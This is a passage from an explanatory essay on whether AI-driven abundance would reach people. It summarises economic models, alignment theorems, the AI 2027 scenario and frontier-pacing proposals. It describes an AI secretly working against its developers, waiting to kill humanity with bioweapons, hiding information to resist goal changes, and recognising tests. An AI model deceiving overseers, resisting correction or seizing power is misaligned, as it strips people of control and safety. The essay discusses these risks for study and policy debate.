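Amodei says all this depends on avoiding the dangers. He set out to describe what happens "if everything goes *right*", and he called the risks the only thing standing between people and a fundamentally positive future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the essay as a picture of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". He also thinks sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort.

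Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the most sweeping version at a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-term outcome. Musk predicts a "universal high income" rather than a basic income that gives everyone just enough to get by, because he expects robots and superintelligence to produce so much that everyone can live very well. He said everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone at the meeting has now. He has also suggested that money may matter less once machines make most things for almost nothing.

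Hilotin points out that nobody has shown how to distribute such wealth on the scale Musk envisions. Musk's forecast also implies that superintelligence will probably serve people. Falling robot prices are not evidence of that, because cheap robots would also be useful to an AI with other goals.

### Cheap houses on expensive land

In Altman's example, you already own the land. Suppose instead that you have to buy a house for $400,000, half for the building and half for the plot. If building costs halve every two years and the price of land stays the same, the house will cost $300,000 after two years and about $206,000 after ten, but never less than the $200,000 price of the plot. The price of land may well rise, because people who spend less on everything else can bid more for the same plots. Altman recognises that the supply of land is fixed and expects land and companies to be the two main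 sources of wealth.

AI could make food, clothing, machines, medicines and software abundant, because producing them takes mostly labour, energy and common materials. Robots can make and install solar panels, so energy could also become abundant, at least until industry runs short of land or overheats the planet.

Status can't become abundant, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth. If everyone's income doubles, everyone's rank stays the same. Human attention is also limited, because each hour of one-to-one attention takes an hour of someone else's time. An AI tutor or doctor could replace many of those hours and might do the job better, but it can't supply a human audience to everyone who wants one.

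How much this matters depends on whether abundance means meeting people's needs or giving them everything they want. Earth has room for everyone to have a good home, but not for everyone to have a flat overlooking Central Park.

### Abundance by assumption

One venture capitalist thinks abundance is achievable in the long run but objects that abundance scenarios use AI as a *deus ex machina*, a contrived device that resolves the plot. The scenarios leave out who would hold power, including how much the AI systems would hold, and in effect assume that alignment is solved. A favourite model for such a future is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent "Minds" look after a society without poverty, but those Minds are benevolent because Banks wrote them that way.

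The objection applies strongly to Altman's essay and Musk's remarks, but less to Amodei's essay, because he states the condition openly. Knowing what people stand to gain if everything goes right is useful, but it is no reason to expect that outcome.

### One decision, two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that shows how much depends on this condition. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. In October an employee leaks a memo suggesting that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which they carry on racing and another in which they vote 6–4 to slow down.

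In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 ends up caring about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects, though nobody gave it bad goals on purpose. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. The scenario includes a guess at how such training could change what an AI wants. At first the AI gathers information and resources in order to be a helpful assistant. Working out each time why information and resources would help uses computing power, so training gradually removes that step. Gathering them then changes from an instrumental goal into a final one, which the AI pursues for its own sake.

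| | If they race | If they slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What the leading AI wants | More research, knowledge and influence | What its written principles and its overseers tell it |
| Who holds power in 2029 | The AI, though politicians still seem to govern | 10 to 20 executives and officials who control the AI |
| How most people live in 2029 | On a luxurious basic income | On a generous basic income or in makeshift government jobs |
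| What becomes of the Earth | Datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover it, and people are dead | People still live on it, under a world government that America dominates |
| What becomes of space | The AI takes it | People settle the solar system, but a misaligned Chinese AI gets a share of space |

The third row is almost the same in both columns. In both endings, AI systems in government handle the loss of jobs "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", and new medicines arrive every week. By the end of 2029, in the ending where people race, they have everything Musk promised, including cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. To most of them, alignment appears to be solved.

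The AI is only waiting, because it would lose very little by starting to settle space a few years late but could lose everything if it attempted a coup too early and failed. In Thompson's model, patience leads an AI to tax people instead of robbing them. In this scenario it only delays the betrayal, because the AI will soon have no use for people. By early 2030 its robots have filled the industrial zones and much of the ocean. It builds around the towns for about three months, then decides that people are too much in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It keeps scans of their brains and breeds humanlike creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, which sit in offices and approve of its work.

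When the committee slows down, researchers question copies of Agent-4 separately, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the system down. They replace it with a weaker AI that has to reason in plain English, so people can read its thoughts, and use it to work out how to train an aligned one. But by the time superintelligence arrives in April 2028, AI systems have written most of the safety tests. The researchers can't be sure the superintelligence is aligned, and they can't tell from how well people are living in either ending.

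Even with aligned AI, the slowdown scenario leaves most people with little power. Everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable, and the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it plausible that these few would return control to elected bodies, but also that they would keep it permanently.

They don't recommend either course, and they say the happier ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. A story like this can show how events might fit together, but not how likely they are. It does show that a period of real abundance is compatible with an AI that will later kill everyone.

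### Is the story still on schedule?

When the team published the story in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. Their median estimates, the dates by which they gave such AI even odds of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. By July they had raised this figure to about 75 per cent.

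In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story. All six now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before November, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

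METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It also concerns AI research, which mostly happens on computers. An AI would still need many more robots before it could either enrich everyone or cover the Earth with laboratories.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

If the same technology could make everyone rich or kill them, people need a way to weigh the two outcomes. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when they should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. An earlier version of the paper (Jones, 2023) answers this with a simple model.

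In the model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* and has a probability *h* of killing everyone. Let *L* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Average consumption there is about $40,000 a year, so *L* is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

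*h* × *L* < *g*

Jones supposes that AI would raise consumption by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is worth 6 per cent of consumption, less than the gain, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and they should never start. The answer can therefore depend on one percentage point of risk, and Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

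If people go ahead, they get richer and *L* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. In this example they should stop when *L* reaches 10. When that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that wellbeing approaches a ceiling. The table gives Jones's results for a risk of 1 per cent a year.

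| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and Jones's other figures, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and death counts as zero. That gives 6 for today and 7 for infinite wealth. People should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction to become infinitely rich, since a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth 6, the same as today.

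The largest acceptable risk depends heavily on how the gains are distributed. If everyone starts with average consumption, but only one person in a hundred becomes infinitely rich and the rest gain nothing, average wellbeing rises from 6 to 6.01. The largest acceptable risk then falls from one in seven to about one in 600.

Longer lives can justify much more risk than extra wealth, because they add years of life, which is what extinction would take away. If AI could extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, and they cared only about their expected years of life, they would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of dying at once. They would accept less if they also cared about people not yet born. But Jones finds that longer lives can make large risks acceptable even to a planner who gives the future a lot of weight. The strongest case for developing AI quickly therefore rests on the medical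 promises in the abundance scenarios.

Rich people should also accept less risk than poor people. With γ = 2, *L* equals 7*c* − 1. For someone who consumes half the American average, *L* is only 2.5, so even a risk of 2 per cent a year is worth taking. For someone who consumes twice the average, *L* is 13, and a risk of 1 per cent is too high. They can't each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill both of them. By this reasoning, the very rich people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, unless they hope to gain something other than money.

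All these figures come from models that use a single number, γ, for both how willing a person is to shift consumption from one year to another and how much extinction risk humanity will accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that there is no strong reason to think the two should match. Jones's simple model also allows only two outcomes, in which everyone is richer or everyone is dead. It leaves out the possibility that people live comfortably but have lost control of the world's resources, so it can't be used to work out how much risk of that to accept.

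### A slower road to the same place

Jones's rule can favour a slowdown even for people who want to be rich. Suppose that going slowly cuts growth from 10 to 5 per cent a year and the yearly risk from 2 to 0.2 per cent. With γ = 2, people would refuse to start at the faster pace, but at the slower pace they should continue until *L* reaches 25. That takes about 26 years, makes them 3.7 times as rich, and carries a total risk of about 5 per cent.

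The *AI 2027* team now recommends a slower course. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal and each can check that the other is keeping it. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy still roughly doubles every year. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team also wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), so that outsiders can check their work.

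If growth could be that fast during a slowdown, people would lose little wealth by waiting. They might lose more in health, because some would die before cures arrived. So it matters a lot whether a slowdown would also delay medicine, or only the most dangerous kinds of AI.

### When growth is the goal

Some economists object to the growth itself. The "post-growth" school thinks wealthy countries should stop treating a larger economy as a goal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from this school, argues that companies in an economy devoted to endless growth will train AI to pursue endless growth too. Like making as many paperclips as possible, endless growth is a goal that can never be completed, and a superintelligence pursuing it might treat people as one more resource to use up.

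Developers train AI to complete tasks and please users, not to enlarge the economy. The argument is more convincing about competition, since companies racing for profit have less time to check what their systems have learned. Agent-4 gets its goals in roughly this way.

O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that abundance would be good for the planet. When factories learn to use less material for each product, people tend to buy more, which economists call the rebound effect. At Altman's rate, prices would fall to a thirty-second of today's in ten years. If people then bought 32 times as much, the economy would use 32 times the materials unless each product needed less. O'Neill and colleagues also worry that people would lose their sense of purpose. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying ones, based on estimates from 2013. In estimates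 from 2023, that pattern had weakened or even reversed, as AI became able to do some of the work of teachers and therapists.

This school of thought wants AI to aim for enough rather than as much as possible. AI would have to meet several minimum standards at once, such as food, health and education for everyone, while keeping resource use below fixed limits. For example, governments could cap the energy that data centres use. This need not keep poor countries poor, because the school criticises growth in wealthy ones, and O'Neill and colleagues want everyone's basic needs met.

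The upper limits make this safer than an ordinary satisficer, which has a target to reach but no limit on what it uses. But a government can enforce a cap on a data centre only while it can cut off the power. If an AI had its own power stations, the cap would hold only if the AI kept to it voluntarily.

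## How well aligned must AI be for abundance to reach people?

A cap on energy use protects people only from the harms its designers foresaw, and an AI's goal has the same weakness. In the Greek story, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the story to introduce a mathematical model of an AI whose goal includes only some of what people value.

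### Two wishes out of four

In the model, people care about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People tell the AI about only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise its score on those.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four things but give the system only two of them, ad revenue and the quality of users' engagement, as its goal. The same numbers can describe a country. Let A be manufactured goods, B medical care, C clean water and D people's say over how the land is used. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, none of the four can fall below zero, and people's wellbeing is the sum A + B + C + D. Because the limit applies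 to the squares, each additional unit of any of the four uses up more of the 100 than the last. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

The country starts out poor, but its rivers are clean and its people govern themselves. They ask an AI for goods and medicine and don't mention water or land.

| Goods and medicine (A and B, each) | Water and say over land (C and D, each) | The AI's score (A + B) | People's wellbeing (all four) |
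|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People become better off during the first two-thirds of the rise in the AI's score. They then start to lose, but they are no worse off than at the start until the score reaches 14, about 99 per cent of the way to the maximum. The rest of the rise adds only 0.14 to goods and medicine combined, and it takes all the water and all the say that people have left. The early gains show only that people had asked for things they were short of, so a government that judged the AI by its first few years would wrongly conclude that it had given the AI the right goal.

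Under Theorem 1, if the AI's score always rises with each attribute it knows about, and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its floor. If the goal omitted clean water and some remained in the final state, the AI could use up a little more of it, spend the freed budget on goods and score higher, so that state would not be final.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reached a similar conclusion about an agent that is indifferent to the place where people live, whereas in this example people chose the goal themselves and got half of it right. The sum understates the harm, because wellbeing falls only from 16 to 14.1 even though people with no water die. Theorem 1 holds however people weigh the attributes against one another.

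### When the loss has no limit

The floor of zero limits how much the country can lose. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit, whichever attributes people leave out.

One condition is that, for any chosen level of wellbeing, however low, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch away to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The other condition is that something missing from the AI's goal can fall far enough. If both hold, the AI eventually brings people down to the chosen level or below it, even if it takes the route that is best for them.

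For example, suppose people value goods, A, and clean air, C, and the total value to them is A + C. Suppose also that A²/20 + C can be at most 100, and that C has no lower limit. With no goods and C at 100, the total is 100. An AI whose objective includes only goods first raises the total to 105, when A is 10. As it keeps increasing A, the total falls to −300 when A is 100 and −1,700 when A is 200.

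If each unit of goods always used up one unit of clean air, the total would stay at 100 however much clean air the AI traded for goods. The trade-off would never get worse, so the first condition would not be met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect trouble when each extra unit of something is worth less or takes more to produce than the one before, which is true of most things people buy.

Most things that matter to people can only get so bad, so "unlimited" means as bad as possible, which for food, water or air is fatal. The theorems also assume an AI that never stops improving its score. The business agents that were idle for more than half of their test don't fit that assumption, though their developers would presumably like them to do more.

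### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to review the AI's goal regularly. At set intervals, people look at the state of the world and decide whether to keep the goal, change it or switch the AI off. Each time, they tell the AI about whatever would now bring them the most wellbeing per unit of budget.

At the start of the example, spending on goods adds 0.5 to wellbeing per unit of budget, while spending on water adds only 0.07, so asking for goods and medicine was the right choice. When all four attributes reach 5, spending on any of them adds 0.1 per unit. People should stop the AI at that point, because wellbeing has reached 20, the most this budget allows.

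Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when people choose the goal this way, any small rise in the AI's score makes them better off, provided that the AI isn't wasteful. A wasteful AI might wreck a river to make one more spoon. Its score would rise, but people would be worse off no matter how soon they checked, so the best policy is to switch such an AI off immediately.

The AI must also change the world slowly relative to how often people check on it. Suppose A and B each rise by 0.5 a month. People who check every month can stop the AI when A and B reach 5, after eight months. If they check once a year, A and B have reached 7 by the first check, and people have lost all their gains. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, even a monthly check is too late, because A and B have reached 6 by then and the water runs out within another week.

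Above all, the AI has to accept the change. Its score is 10 when all four attributes are at 5, but it could reach 14.1 if nobody interfered. So, like the paperclip maximiser, it has a reason to resist, perhaps by hiding the state of the rivers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their solution, which spares people from listing everything they value in advance, works only if the AI doesn't resist when people adjust its goal.

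They also consider forbidding the AI to change anything its goal leaves out. In the example, this achieves nothing at first, because water and self-government already take up 98 of the 100 units, and goods and medicine use the other two. But if new technology doubled the budget to 200, the AI could raise goods and medicine to about 7.1 each without touching the rest, and wellbeing would reach 28.3. The abundance scenarios describe this kind of growth, in which people gain new things and lose nothing. However, it is difficult to make an AI leave alone the many things that nobody has listed.

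### Surviving, keeping and sharing

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes "safety", which means avoiding a loss of control, from "benefits", which means getting the main gains that superintelligence could bring. For Carlsmith, the problem is that pursuing the benefits can lead to a loss of control. Dividing safety further helps when considering the world's resources, because people might survive but lose what they own.

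| | People survive | People keep what they have | People share in the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concern | Slight concern may be enough once an AI is in power, but not while it is taking over | Enough to outweigh whatever the AI could do with people's land, energy and savings | Enough for the AI to hand over new wealth that it could use itself |
| Completeness of the goal | The people now alive and whatever keeps them alive | Also their property and their power to decide about it | Also things people don't yet know they will want |
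| Correctability | Needed unless the goal is already right about survival | Needed, because people who can't overrule the AI own things only with its consent | Needed repeatedly, as people's wants change |
| Coverage of powerful systems | Every system that could kill everyone | Every system that could rob people or outbid them for land | The systems that produce most of the wealth |
| Durability | For ever, since nobody can undo extinction | For as long as AI is stronger than people | For as long as growth continues |

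People can share in the growth for a while without any of this. Thompson's tax-collecting AI lets them prosper because it needs their work. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, they live in luxury until the AI kills them. The last column therefore describes what it takes for people to share in the growth and keep doing so.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* argues that an AI probably doesn't need to care about everything people would want after careful thought. That would relax what looks like the hardest condition, completeness, since nobody can list everything that people value. It may be enough for the AI to answer questions honestly, along with some way to block actions when the answers are bad. Before the AI in the example built another factory, people could ask what would happen to the river. They could also ask whether the plan would do anything they would object to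 if they knew about it, which covers harms they hadn't thought of. With this approach, the AI's goal could be less complete, but the AI would have to be more honest, and people would have to act on its answers.

Ensuring that every powerful AI system is safe gets harder as more developers build them. If there are twenty such systems and each has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 82 per cent, assuming that they fail independently. Their failures may be correlated, however, because developers use similar training methods. If each system's chance of being safe stays the same, correlation makes it more likely that all of them are safe, but also more likely that none are, which would leave no safe system to restrain the others. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If that works, most of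 the powerful systems would need to be safe, rather than all of them.

Durability is also demanding, because small risks compound over time. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. It helps a great deal if people can correct the AI, because the arrangement can then survive several failures. An AI that nobody can correct has to be right from the beginning and stay right.

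### Do models already have good enough values?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the AI's goal leaves out some things people value entirely, such as clean water. Today's language models were trained on text about nearly everything people value, so perhaps their goals leave nothing out and at worst give some things the wrong weight. The philosopher Neth made a related criticism in 2026, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only goals that omit some attributes entirely, and not goals that are sensitive to every attribute but too simple.

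Wrong weights can be surprisingly harmless. Suppose the AI in the example values goods and medicine correctly, but gives water and self-government only a fraction of their proper weight, and maximises its score.

| Weight on C and D (1 is correct) | Final A and B, each | Final C and D, each | People's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1/7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
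| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

An AI that gives half the proper weight to water and self-government still delivers three-quarters of the possible gain, and people benefit at any weight above one-seventh. This supports the view that training only needs to produce roughly decent values.

But this result depends on diminishing returns. Each additional unit of water produces fewer goods, so even an AI with a weak concern for water eventually stops using more. If each unit of water always produced one unit of goods, an AI that gave water 99 per cent of its proper weight would use all of it.

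In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study goals that match people's for nearly every possible state of the world. In their example, an AI controls two switches on a railway. People like it best when both trains go straight, and worst when both turn, because the trains then crash. If the AI values three of the four settings exactly as people do but by mistake gives the crash the highest score, it chooses the crash.

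Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a goal that is wrong about a single state can lead a sufficiently strong AI to bring about the worst one. For example, 20 switches have about a million settings, and a mistake about one of them is enough. Inspectors who tested 10,000 settings at random would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the error, but an AI that searches every setting for the highest score will always find it. People can tolerate more errors if they regard more states as perfect.

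The proof shows that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one. A trained model's errors are probably less perverse than scoring a train crash above everything else. Still, honesty varied from one model to the next in the vending-machine tests, so developers can't yet count on getting even roughly the values they want. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

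### Plenty from weaker machines

An AI too weak to resist correction can be useful without good values, just as a firm can profit from an employee who would steal if nobody checked the till. Carlsmith accepts that people could avoid failure without solving the alignment problem, either by seeking similar benefits without building superintelligent agents or by using such agents only in restricted ways.

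*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this idea some mathematical support. The paper is about AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes, such as curing cancer by any method that works. Developers want such goals because they can reward a result without knowing how to reach it. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such goal leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough. To prevent this, developers would have to give the AI an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

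The danger of misaligned AI comes from its competence. A humanoid robot that moved at random would just fall over, and a coding agent for an electricity company that typed at random would hardly ever write a change that the engineers accepted, let alone one that brought down the grid. But a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world into something that no longer supports life.

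Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the earlier example of the country, an AI that can raise goods and medicine to 5 but no further gives people the best result their budget allows, even though its goal is as incomplete as before.

People might still become much wealthier under such limits. Binder's calculation that output could double every year depends on robots that can do factory work, but not on superintelligence. Medical research at the pace Amodei forecasts may depend more on great intelligence. If people stopped at weaker AI, they might therefore get cheap houses sooner than cures for diseases.

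But the right amount of capability is hard to recognise. In the example, wellbeing rises until the AI's capability reaches 5, where it peaks, so people who look only at their wellbeing have no sign that they should stop there. Competitors also have to respect the same limit, because the first AI to exceed it would have much to gain from taking over an economy full of capable robots.

### Goals that an AI can finish

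Developers could instead build a powerful AI with modest goals. A goal such as "keep a million tonnes of grain in store" can be achieved, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible", and thousands of such modest goals might add up to abundance.

An AI may keep seeking resources even when it is almost certain to achieve its goal. Suppose it scores 1 if a stock of grain is still there at the end of the year and 0 if it isn't. Once the barns are full, the chance of success might be 99.9 per cent. A second set of barns would raise it to 99.99 per cent, and guards, spare power stations and control of the weather would raise it further. An AI that maximises its expected score always has a use for more resources, though each addition helps less. Because it has so little left to gain, even a slight concern for people might be enough to stop it.

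Cross and colleagues prefer designs that limit how hard an AI pursues its goal. One is the "quantilizer", which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of taking the one with the highest score.

On the railway with 20 switches, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent of settings has about 10,500 options, only one of which causes the crash. That is far safer than always choosing the crash, but if it set the switches once a minute, it would still wreck two trains about once a week. Quantilizers therefore suit decisions that an AI makes rarely. They are also less useful if many of the best-scoring plans are bad, for example if most of the best ways to store grain involved taking someone's land.

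A modest AI also does nothing about an ambitious one, and Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to favour the ambitious kind.

### Waiting periods and speed limits

All these approaches take time, which developers racing one another don't have. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Amodei still hoped for "a world of abundance and empowerment", and wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

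He made more detailed proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, which is roughly how Jones's model treats it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He wants a law with five parts for companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models:

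- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
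- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period addresses the same problem as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that AI must not change the world faster than people can react. Testing could reveal a model's goals and whether it accepts correction, though this is harder with models that recognise tests. A law would also apply these rules to companies that wouldn't adopt them by choice.

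*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

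Critics who worry most about AI risk think the plan gains far too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These figures come from a forecasting model and are uncertain, and those for the waiting periods rest on the generous assumption that companies would apply the wait to every improvement.

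The mathematician Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models lead to an AI nobody can stop, waiting 14 days after each one delays that AI by 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and suggests that Amodei must believe they will do the same for stronger ones, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise.

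David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the makers of many small, specialised models can't. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), however, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That answers much of Sacks's objection, but it leaves out smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

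OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman doubt that alignment alone would be enough. They proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People would struggle to revise an AI's goal if they couldn't tell how it was pursuing that goal.

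Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time people need. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates, according to Parekh, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with confidence, and wants the United States to pause now and seek a deal with China. If Lifland is right, an American law alone can't provide enough time, because Chinese developers would catch up long before the work was done.

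## If AI is aligned, which people get the resources?

Suppose researchers do get the time they need, and every AI does what its owner wants. A landlord asks one system to get as much rent as the law allows from a block of flats, and a tenant asks another to find somewhere cheaper. Both systems do exactly what their users intend, but the tenant still needs a home, and the landlord still owns the flats and can probably pay for the better AI.

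An obedient AI helps its owner keep and increase what they have. If most AI is obedient, the division of the world's resources will depend mainly on who owned what when AI arrived, and on how governments respond. An AI with good values of its own might side with a tenant against a landlord, so few landlords would buy one.

### Obedience and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that making AI obedient could also replace one kind of catastrophe with another. A powerful AI that ignores its makers' wishes might take over, but nobody could use it to carry out a long plan of conquest, because it wouldn't stick to the plan. Once an AI reliably follows orders, a president, a company or a thief with a stolen copy could use it to dominate everyone else.

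Today's alignment methods work for bad goals as well as good ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes it produce more of the kind they rated highly. Whoever instructs the raters can choose what they reward, whether that is politeness or loyalty to a dictator. A small amount of further training can also remove a company's safeguards.

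Correctability makes this worse. People need to be able to revise an AI's goal in case they got it wrong, but then whoever gets hold of the controls can revise it too. An AI that firmly resisted misuse would be harder to steal but also harder to correct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inescapable. In principle, an AI could serve everyone whose interests count, leaving no outsiders for it to harm, but this protects people only while nobody can retrain it. Developers could also make a takeover less likely without making AI more obedient, for instance by giving it goals limited in time and space. Or they could work on robustness, so that a model keeps behaving as trained when someone tries to trick it.

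They trust governments more. External risk assessments, liability for harm and a slower race between companies or states would reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it stops a few companies from holding all the power but gives the same power to anyone who wants to do harm.

The argument is presented as speculative and covers only a few training methods. It is most convincing when applied to the people who run AI companies and governments, because they can retrain a model and don't need to trick it.

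### Hammers, hands and robots

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel describe how, once machines do all the work, an owner could end up with nearly everything through ordinary saving, without conquering anyone. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, wasteful heirs or heavy taxes break it up. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

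A workshop with two carpenters gets a lot of use out of two hammers and very little out of a third. If the owners keep buying hammers, each hammer earns less, and the carpenters can ask for higher wages because carpenters are now in short supply. Economists say that labour and capital complement each other. This helps explain why the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries even though they have accumulated far more capital.

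A robot carpenter can work without a human, so the thousandth is nearly as useful as the first. Owners can therefore keep adding robots without driving down what each one earns. The share of income that goes to capital then rises towards 100 per cent, and people's incomes come to depend on what they own.

Ownership is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the listed shares held by the public, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Many people in the poorer half own at least part of a house, but a house is no help in building robots. The price of a typical American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which could hold solar panels.

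Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### Two households

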